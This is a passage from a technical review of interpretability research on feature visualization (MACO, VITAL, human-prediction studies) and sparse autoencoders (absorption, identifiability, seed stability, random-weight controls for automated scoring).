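The number β sets how much the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table gives an invented example of a unit that responds to fur, but much more strongly to a noise pattern that almost never occurs in photographs.

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Activation | Share when β = 1 | Share when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fur | 99% | 0 | 40% | Less than 0.001% |
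| With fur | 1% | 5 | 60% | 0.09% |
| Noise pattern | One in a trillion | 20 | 0.02% | 99.9% |

When β is 0, the images are ordinary photographs and contain no information about the unit. When β is 1, most show fur, and when β is 2, nearly all show the noise. Both of the last two columns are accurate, because the unit is usually activated by fur but can also be activated by the noise.

The logarithm of q is β times the activation plus log p(x), which penalizes unlikely images. Other regularized explanations combine fit and penalty in the same way. Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model to sample from q, so the samples can still contain details that come from the diffusion model's learned distribution of natural images.

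They measure faithfulness by average activation, but by that standard the noise pattern would be the most faithful picture in the example. An image can strongly activate a unit without showing what the unit responds to in ordinary use.

Zhou and colleagues also found a weakness in dataset searches. If a researcher keeps every photograph that activates a unit above a high threshold, many will be only just above it, because very high activations are rare. A small change in the threshold can then replace many of the examples and make the unit appear to detect something else.

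### MACO

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the 2017 method no longer worked well on large modern networks. On a vision transformer, its images contained far more high-frequency detail than photographs do. Their alternative, MACO, holds constant the amount of each spatial frequency in an image.

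Each wave has a *magnitude*, which is its strength, and a *phase*, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets the magnitudes to their averages over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r × e^(iφ))

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes, φ for the phases, and F⁻¹ for the conversion from waves to pixels. MACO needs no penalty weight because the optimizer can't change the magnitudes. MACO also adds noise to the image and crops it at random during optimization.

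Fel and colleagues chose this constraint partly because people recognize objects mainly from phase. This fact about human vision supports the claim that the images will be legible more directly than the claim that they will be faithful. If a transformer depends on fine detail, the constraint will hide some of that dependence.

MACO fixes the Fourier magnitudes of its images, which also fixes the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels (counting opposite edges of the image as neighbours). By this measure, every MACO image is equally rough, so the image for a unit that responds to clear sky would be as rough as the image for one that responds to gravel.

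*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualize the units behind a classifier's decision and describes the result as staying "within the natural image distribution". This is an overstatement, because MACO's magnitude constraint excludes many unnatural images but not all. For example, an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy noise.

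### Tests of MACO

Fel and colleagues made 500 class visualizations for each of three networks. MACO's images were 19% to 40% closer to photographs of the class, measured by the networks' internal activations, than images from the 2017 Fourier method. Six other classifiers assigned 48% to 97% of MACO's images to the intended class, depending on the classifier and network, compared with 20% to 64% for the Fourier method.

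These results show that MACO's pictures look more like their classes, but they are weaker evidence about the network MACO is explaining. If that network had learned to recognize huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful picture might be mostly snow, and other classifiers would not recognize it as a husky.

The next experiments removed parts of the method one at a time. The *transparency map* in the table hides areas that had little influence during the search.

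| Version, tested on the FlexiViT transformer | Distance from photographs of the class (lower is closer) | Logit (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Full MACO | 572 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency map | 618 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without random transformations | 736 | 12.4 |

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the logit but made the images less like photographs, which is the expected trade-off. Full MACO still did better than the full Fourier method on both measures, so a better prior can improve both, at least when the alternative is poor.

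Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures helped people predict which image would activate a unit more. They showed 174 participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked them to choose one. Compared with no visualization, MACO's pictures doubled the odds of a correct answer with the transparency map and multiplied them by 2.5 without it. The difference between the two MACO versions was not statistically significant, nor was the effect of the Fourier pictures.

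Because the experiment included a group that saw no visualization, its result is stronger evidence than ratings of clarity. But all the units represented classes, such as "peacock" or "broccoli", so a participant who recognized a peacock in the visualization could choose the copy in which the peacock was less covered. The experiment shows that MACO communicates the class well, but it does not show whether MACO reveals an unexpected cue. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing such a cue may require an image without a natural spectrum, which would score worse on their other measures.

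### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximization with a method that creates an image whose internal activations have a similar distribution to those of about 50 real reference images. The references are random photographs of the class when the method visualizes a class, and the small image patches that activate a unit most when it visualizes a unit inside the network.

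VITAL sorts a channel's activations in the generated image and compares them with sorted reference values. Suppose the activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3, and the reference values are 0, 1 and 2. Matching by rank gives the positions targets of 2, 0 and 1, and the optimizer reduces the squared differences from these targets. A picture that repeats an eye everywhere would produce too many high activations, so the optimizer would remove most of the eyes. VITAL also uses a light TV penalty.

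Reference patches can share features that don't affect the unit, such as grass behind many animals. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a *relevance score*, which estimates how much that activation contributed to the unit. The main class visualizations don't use these scores. They match earlier layers to photographs chosen by their label, so the class unit's own weights don't affect the picture. If someone swapped the final weights for "tiger" and "broccoli", the picture for "tiger" would still show a tiger.

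When Görgün and colleagues added relevance scores to the visualization of "agaric", a mushroom, the picture concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spores. They describe the choice of whether to use these scores as a trade-off between a picture people can interpret and one faithful to the network's reasoning. By that account, the main class pictures favour legibility.

### Tests of VITAL

The table shows how often ResNet50, the network under study, and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, each assigned the requested class to the visualizations. DeepInversion is an earlier method that maximizes the class score and matches feature statistics.

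| Images | Recognized by ResNet50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

VITAL's images are much easier to recognize, largely because they copy the statistics of real photographs. For one vision transformer, CLIP recognized VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%). Images that look typical of a class can score this well without showing how the transformer recognizes that class.

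Another experiment shows how much the reference images matter. When Görgün and colleagues contaminated each class's references with 20 images from outside the class, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50's stayed at 99.9%. The network's own classification therefore did not reveal that the references were wrong.

The results for units inside the network are more informative about activation. Görgün and colleagues compared the activations from synthetic images with those from the 50 photographs that activated each unit most, using 90 units of ResNet50. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these photographs. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The Fourier method and MACO try to maximize activation, but their images usually activated the unit less than these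 photographs did, either because of the prior or because the search was unfinished.

In a user study, 58 participants gave VITAL's pictures higher ratings and described them in words closer to the correct class. For units inside the network, participants rated how well each picture matched photographs that strongly activated the unit. These ratings partly measure what VITAL optimizes, since it creates its pictures by matching such photographs.

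Another 42 people predicted which image would activate a unit more. For nine units inside ResNet50, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. For four class units, the figures were 100%, 92.9% and 90.5%, and DeepInversion also reached 100%. The differences between methods were small, and the reported results don't include accuracy for people who saw no visualization or only the reference photographs. Without accuracy for the photographs alone, it is unclear what VITAL's picture adds to the photographs it came from.

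### A different path through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes a visualization in the same way as the photographs it should explain. They used the 2017 method on the output units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), where each unit represents a known class. At each layer, they correlated the activations for a visualization with those for photographs of the same class.

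On a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, the visualizations scored close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers. In these layers, photographs of cats resembled a cat visualization about as little as they resembled photographs of pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third.

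Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The networks processed the visualizations differently from natural images, even in layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. Those differences are harder to dismiss than differences in the earliest layers, which might be harmless since a picture can have unusual colours and still show a cat.

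Despite this result, a visualization might still correctly show that a unit responds to pointed ears, even if the network detects ears in the visualization and in photographs through different earlier units. It would then be faithful about what the unit responds to but misleading about how the network produces that response.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend this test for new visualization methods, but describe passing it as necessary, not sufficient. A good score would be especially weak evidence for VITAL, because VITAL directly optimizes the similarity of internal activations. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that visualizations of its units show unrelated images, while barely changing how it classifies photographs.

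### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Even a perfect search for the images that activate a unit most and least, with no prior, would leave much about the unit unknown. Geirhos and colleagues proved this for a viewer who sees those images, knows their activation values, and has to predict the unit's activation for any other image.

Without further information, a viewer can always guess the midpoint, which is wrong by at most 0.5 if activations range from 0 to 1. The theorem states that no method of predicting activations from the two images can guarantee a smaller error for every image. For any unit, another unit exists with the same two images and the same two values, but its activation for some image is at least 0.5 away from the prediction. This holds for neural networks in general, and also for piecewise linear functions and increasing functions.

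Suppose an input x runs from 0 to 1, and two units each have activation 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays close to 0 until x = 0.9 and then rises steeply. The second is already close to 1 at x = 0.1 and then rises slowly. Their visualizations are identical, but at x = 0.5 the first unit is almost inactive and the second is almost fully active.

A simple linear unit can have the same problem. If an image has two pixels with values a and b between 0 and 1, the units 3a + b and a + 3b both have their minimum when both pixels are 0 and their maximum when both are 1. But when only the first pixel is on, the first unit's activation is 3 and the second's is 1. Geirhos and colleagues found that reliable prediction is possible if the function is known to be linear with a single input, but not if it has more inputs.

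The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that visualizations are useless for typical trained units. Researchers can measure how much visualizations help in practice by testing people's predictions.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) showed participants examples of images that strongly and weakly activate a unit in Inception-V1. The examples were either photographs or visualizations made with the 2017 method. Participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought activated the unit more.

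In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task, which Fel and colleagues later adapted. Participants saw two copies of one photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and were asked to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. The table combines both studies' main results. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

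| Task | No examples | Visualizations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different photographs, nine examples of each extreme | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two different photographs, one strongly activating example | – | About 65% | 73% |
| Two copies with different parts covered, nine examples | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

In the first experiment, visualizations clearly helped, but photographs helped more. Participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and more confidently with photographs. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other participants, or between randomly chosen units and units picked for their clear visualizations.

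The new images were also photographs, which may have made them easier to match with other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how units behave on natural images. That is a good defence of the task for ordinary use, but not for investigating a deliberately manipulated image.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By this measure, visualizations raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points in the first task but only seven when parts of the photograph were covered. In that second case, always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would have been right about 63% of the time, so most of the participants' 67% accuracy required no knowledge of the unit.

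Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the comparison to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. Participants were about 80% accurate with photographs, which helped more than visualizations did for every network. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

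Visualizations helped significantly more with an adversarially trained ResNet50 than with an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network has fewer fine patterns for the optimizer to exploit, so part of the usual problem probably comes from noise that the image prior failed to exclude. But accuracy with the examples fell sharply when the two photographs activated the unit more similarly.

### Separating the prior from the maximum

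The prior is at fault when noise dominates a visualization or a generator draws a whole dog around a nose. Repeating the search with a different prior can expose the problem, because details that appear with only one prior are doubtful. Another check is to remove a detail and measure the activation again. For example, covering the eyes in the visualization of the dog-fur unit would show whether they contributed. *Feature Visualization* uses a term that makes pictures of the same unit differ, and warns that even this term can introduce unrelated details such as eyes.

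Other failures occur because one image can't show everything a unit responds to. In GoogLeNet, one unit responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A synthetic image or photograph of a cat would be accurate but incomplete. A more realistic prior would not reveal the response to cars, but a varied set of images might.

Experiments with people help separate these problems. In the first task of Borowski and colleagues, the visualizations and the photographs all showed extremes, so that limitation can't explain why participants did ten percentage points better with photographs. The gap must come from differences between the synthetic and natural pictures, including the effects of the prior and the advantage of matching photographs with photographs. But accuracy was only 73% with a single photograph, and even people who saw many photographs struggled when the activations were less extreme. A better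 image prior would not solve those problems. Because a search for the maximum produces only extremes, viewers would need dataset examples from the whole range of activations.

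## Sparsity penalties in dictionaries of features

The GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies may do so because the network spreads several unrelated concepts over the same units. Researchers train sparse dictionaries to separate these concepts. They assume that only a few concepts are present in any one input, and impose this assumption by penalizing active latents or limiting how many can be active.

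### More features than dimensions

In work on sparse dictionaries, a *feature* is something the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French", and a *latent* is an SAE's estimate of a feature. An activation of 768 numbers can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can store more features than that if their directions overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*.

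*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

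Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If one feature is present with a value of 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or 0.31, even if the neighbour is absent. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present with a value of 1, its reading is 0.62, which is still 0.31 after the subtraction. Such errors matter little if features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold far more features.

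Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this applies to real networks. A unit that responds to several things does not prove superposition. Perpendicular feature directions would have the same effect if they didn't line up with the units, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the latents' values z from an activation x, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

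z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, the b terms are learned constants, and σ is a function that switches most latents off. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, often with a penalty:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The directions normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every value in z and double every direction, which would halve an L1 penalty without changing x̂.

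SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) showed that three common choices of σ each correspond to a different penalty. An L1 penalty leads to *soft thresholding*, which subtracts a constant from every score and sets negative results to zero. A standard SAE uses ReLU and learns the subtraction through b_enc. *JumpReLU* corresponds to a penalty on the number of active latents (*L0*). It removes scores below a threshold learned separately for each latent and leaves the others unchanged. *TopK* keeps the k highest scores for each input. *BatchTopK* applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others, and switches to a fixed threshold after training.

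The table applies these rules to two inputs with four latents each. Both thresholds are 0.3, and k is 2.

| Rule | Scores 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0.2 | Scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft thresholding (L1) | 1.7, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 2.0, 1.1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 1.1, 0.6, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |

All four rules exclude negative values. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits two-way concepts such as male and female into separate latents. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k scores furthest from zero, whether positive or negative.

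### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty makes a latent's value too small even when its direction is exactly right. If the true value is 1 and λ is 0.2, the SAE minimizes (1 − z)² + 0.2z. This loss is smallest at z = 0.9, where it is 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct value. At this λ, the penalty lowers every value above 0.1 by 0.1 and sets smaller values to zero, much as Sparse MoreauGrad does with gradient scores.

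A penalty of 0.2 for each active latent doesn't shrink activations, because the penalty is the same at 0.9 and at 1. But it removes weak features entirely. A feature with a value of 0.4 adds 0.2 to the loss if the SAE keeps it and only 0.16 in squared error if the SAE leaves it out. With the L1 penalty, the SAE would keep the same feature at a value of 0.3.

Shrinkage is a fairly mild distortion. It lowers the values of active latents but preserves their order, so the inputs that activate a latent most strongly stay the same.

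### Absorption

Sparsity can also change what a latent represents. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other, so that the activation for "short" is p + c. Two separate latents would each have a value of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along p + c reconstructs the activation equally well with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the merged latent, which leaves the latent for p inactive whenever c is present. Limiting the number of active latents has the same effect, because the merged version uses one latent instead of two.

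In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect and reproduced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with a more common one, the common feature's latent stopped responding to inputs containing both, and the rarer feature's latent represented both directions. The merger does not worsen reconstruction in such a hierarchy, but it would if "short" could appear without its initial S.

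The example of "short" comes from an SAE for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", which activated a different latent. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. This effect was no longer significant after Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent. The model was therefore still using the information that the word starts with S, although the latent that seemed to represent it was inactive.

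Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and there was more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure used probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly takes over. Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring, because a latent that seems to detect deception could miss particular kinds of deception, and the reconstruction error would not reveal this.

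Chanin and colleagues consider ordinary *feature splitting* less harmful. In one SAE, a latent responded to words beginning with a lowercase L and another to words beginning with an uppercase L. Together they still covered the broader concept, and a researcher could easily find both.

### Too few active latents

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that ordinary correlations between features can also distort an SAE's latents if it has to use too few of them.

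An example with two perpendicular features shows why. Among inputs that contain at least one of them, half contain both and a quarter contain each one alone. Each feature has a value of 1 when present, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. With the correct directions, it reconstructs single features perfectly but misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. If each latent tilts 30° towards the other, the error rises from 0 to 0.25 for single features but falls from 1 to 0.13 for pairs. The average drops to 0.19, so training favours the wrong directions.

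In one toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five perpendicular features, of which two were present on average. An SAE that used two latents per input learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 latents per input, and training moved it away from that solution. Four of its latents came to include part of the fifth feature, which often occurred with the features those latents represented. When the correlations were negative, the latents included a negative amount of the fifth feature.

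A larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 present on average:

- With 5 active latents, every latent mixed several features.
- With 11, the SAE recovered the true features.
- With 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

At the lowest limit on active latents, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and the wrong dictionary would have looked better on such a plot.

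The true features of a language model are unknown, so the evidence from language models is indirect. In the toy models, mixing made the latents' directions more similar, and their average similarity was lowest at the correct setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured this similarity in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Performance on *sparse probing*, which tests whether a few latents can detect concepts labelled by people, also peaked at around 200 active latents, whereas many public SAEs use fewer than 100.

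Two measures favor the same setting, which is reasonable evidence that very low limits cause mixing but does not prove that 200 is correct. The similarity curve for Gemma was nearly flat over a wide range, and a dictionary can score well on human labels without matching the model's own features. A single limit may also be too high for some latents and too low for others, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect happened in an SAE with 750 active latents.

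Raising k, the limit on active latents, can make rare latents respond less consistently. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stay active when the text is paraphrased. As k rose from 32 to 128, the probability that a rare latent stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.497, although reconstruction improved. With a larger k, the cut-off more often falls between nearly equal scores, so a small change in wording can replace one latent with another. In the SAE they examined most closely, 94.1% of the active latents nearest the cut-off dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. Some of these losses may be correct, since a latent can represent wording that the paraphrase removed.

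### When sparsity can identify features

Without a sparsity penalty, training an SAE would not favor the model's own directions. For example, if two perpendicular features each have a value of 1 when present, a dictionary along the true directions has an L1 penalty of 1 when one feature is present and 2 when both are. A dictionary rotated by 45°, with negative values allowed, reconstructs every input equally well, and its penalty is always 1.41. The penalty therefore favors the true directions if fewer than 41% of these inputs contain both features, and the rotated ones if more do.

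Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that, if the directions are known, a sparse description is unique when it uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 of them, where μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. This guarantee covers up to five features at once when μ is 0.1, but only one for the pentagon, where μ is 0.81. A description with more features may still be unique. Shi and colleagues describe results in which, for suitable sets of directions, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present.

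An SAE has to learn the directions too, which requires stronger assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions, but it assumes, among other things, a cap on the number of features in each data point. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) analyses the SAE's own loss and proves that the SAE fully recovers the features in the limit where inputs almost never contain more than one. The proof also requires that the SAE has enough latents and that no two feature directions overlap positively. When inputs are less sparse, the SAE can shrink features or lose them.

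Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when two training runs must find nearly the same dictionary, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They proved that this happens if reconstruction is accurate, the latents' values vary enough, no two latents always occur together, and the directions satisfy an *approximate restricted isometry*:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

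D is the dictionary, and z is any combination of the latents active on two observed inputs. When δ is small, adding up the directions roughly preserves the length of z, so different combinations produce clearly different activations. Three directions at 120° to one another fail this condition when all three can be active, because equal amounts of them cancel out and give the same activation as when none is present.

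This theorem guarantees that runs agree, which is weaker than guaranteeing that they find the model's features. Its rule about latents that always occur together applies to the learned latents. "Starts with S" is always present when "short" is, but absorption stops their latents from being active together, so they don't break the rule. Two SAEs could therefore meet the conditions and agree on the same absorbed latents.

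Evidence on whether real models meet such conditions is mixed. Hierarchies like the one behind "short" are common in language. Shi and colleagues also describe concepts that a single direction can't capture because they vary along a curve or span several dimensions. Nobody knows how common these concepts are. Nelson and colleagues measured approximate isometry directly in SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and tried to improve it with an extra penalty. The table gives the agreement between runs. *Dictionary similarity* is the average cosine similarity of matched directions, and *overlap* is the number of matched latents active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

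| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| AbsTopK with isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same with a stronger encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative values increased agreement the most. The isometry penalty reduced agreement on this model but increased the overlap on DINOv2, an image model. On synthetic data, the stronger encoder made the runs agree almost perfectly, but on Pythia-160M it gave the best reconstruction and the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute the gap to optimization difficulties. It could also mean that the model's activations don't have the structure of the synthetic data.

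### Agreement between seeds and sizes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same data from Pythia-160M in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared, and in a larger SAE for Llama 3 8B the figure was 30%. Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run can miss informative latents.

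*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule that compares only decoder directions and allows several latents to match the same one. In its main experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2, a latent reappeared on average in about 75% of the other runs. The next table compares types of SAE with similar numbers of active latents. Latents count as stable if they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if they reappeared in at most 5%.

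| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most reproducible latents but the worst reconstruction. With TopK, latents become less reproducible as k rises. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern in Pythia-70M, where 64% of latents were stable across three seeds at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. The k = 256 setting is extreme, because the model's activations have only 512 dimensions and most latents were rarely active. Even so, raising k to avoid mixed latents may make the dictionary's latents less reproducible.

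Lim and colleagues also found, contrary to their expectations, that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to recur across runs. This complicates *Sparse but Wrong*'s use of low similarity between latents as a sign of a correct dictionary, since every run might reproduce the same crowded group of latents.

The unstable latents are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs lay in much the same *subspace*, a lower-dimensional part of the activation space. If a model represents something in a plane, two SAEs may each describe the plane correctly with a different set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic features, though they caution that it may not explain every unstable latent. The unstable latents also mattered less individually, since removing them harmed reconstruction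 and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The latents also depend on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different seeds agreed less when their dictionaries were larger. A larger SAE may also replace one broad latent with several specific ones. Chanin and colleagues cite a study that trained a second SAE on the directions of the first and split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A researcher could reasonably use either level of detail, so the number of latents does not measure how many features the model has.

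Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms, the mechanisms can't both be correct. That is true of claims about a particular latent, but two SAEs can divide a subspace differently and both describe it correctly. A researcher who names a single latent as part of the model's mechanism should therefore at least check that it reappears when the SAE is trained with another seed.

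Reappearing across runs does not make a latent faithful, however. L1 SAEs are the most consistent across runs, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them too. The sparsity penalty favors merging "starts with S" into the latent for "short" in every run, so a "starts with S" latent that fails to activate on "short" could reappear each time.

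## Random controls for sparse dictionaries

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many to check by hand, so researchers often ask one language model to describe each latent and another to score the description. Two studies used random controls to check such scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed part of the SAE at or near random values. In both studies, several standard scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs on trained models.

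### Automated interpretability scoring

In Korznikov and colleagues' version of the method, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then reads 100 new passages, half of which activate the latent, and uses the description to predict which ones do. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives about 0.5.

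Heap and colleagues describe three related tests. In *simulation*, the language model predicts how active the latent is on each token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In *detection*, it identifies the passages that contain an activating token. In *fuzzing*, it is given passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activated the latent.

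All these scores measure how well a description predicts when a latent is active, not whether the latent affects the model's output. A latent that is active only on the word "papers" is easy to describe and predict, so it might score higher than a latent for sarcasm, even if it had no effect on the output and the sarcasm latent had a strong one.

An inaccurate description can also score well when the inactive passages are a random sample. Suppose a latent responds only to "Toyota", but its description is "car brands". If just one of the 50 inactive passages mentions another brand, the description leads to one mistake and scores 0.99.

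### Transformers with random weights

Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four altered versions:

- **Initial weights:** the model as it was before training.
- **Randomized weights:** random numbers replace all the weights, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each part of the model.
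- **Randomized weights with trained embeddings:** the same, except that the tables for converting tokens to vectors and back keep their trained values.
- **Noise control:** the model keeps its trained weights, but each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs, so the model cannot tell which word it is reading.

On the largest model, fuzzing results overlapped for the trained version and the three versions with random weights, while the noise control was close to chance. Reconstruction was also similar with trained and random weights. The gap in interpretability scores was wider for the smallest model. Heap and colleagues also trained the SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models and got similar results.

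The noise control shows that the scoring method does not rate everything highly. An SAE seems to score well only when each word affects the activations in a consistent way, which can happen in a random network. Suppose the input to a layer is 2f₁ + f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the directions for two words, and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The output is 2Wf₁ + Wf₂. The directions have changed but their coefficients are the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover which words were present. In toy experiments, random networks sometimes made their inputs easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains the results for Pythia.

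The latents in a random model may therefore correctly show that the network passes on the identity of each word. But a high score cannot show that the model learned anything during training.

The descriptions can make such latents seem more meaningful than they are. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, one latent responded most strongly to the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its description began "Nouns denoting people who train others", although the word referred to people only in the tennis passage.

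### Measures that separated the models

Heap and colleagues also measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. The entropy is 0 if the latent responds to only one token and about 2.1 if its activation is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Entropy was generally lower in the models with random weights.

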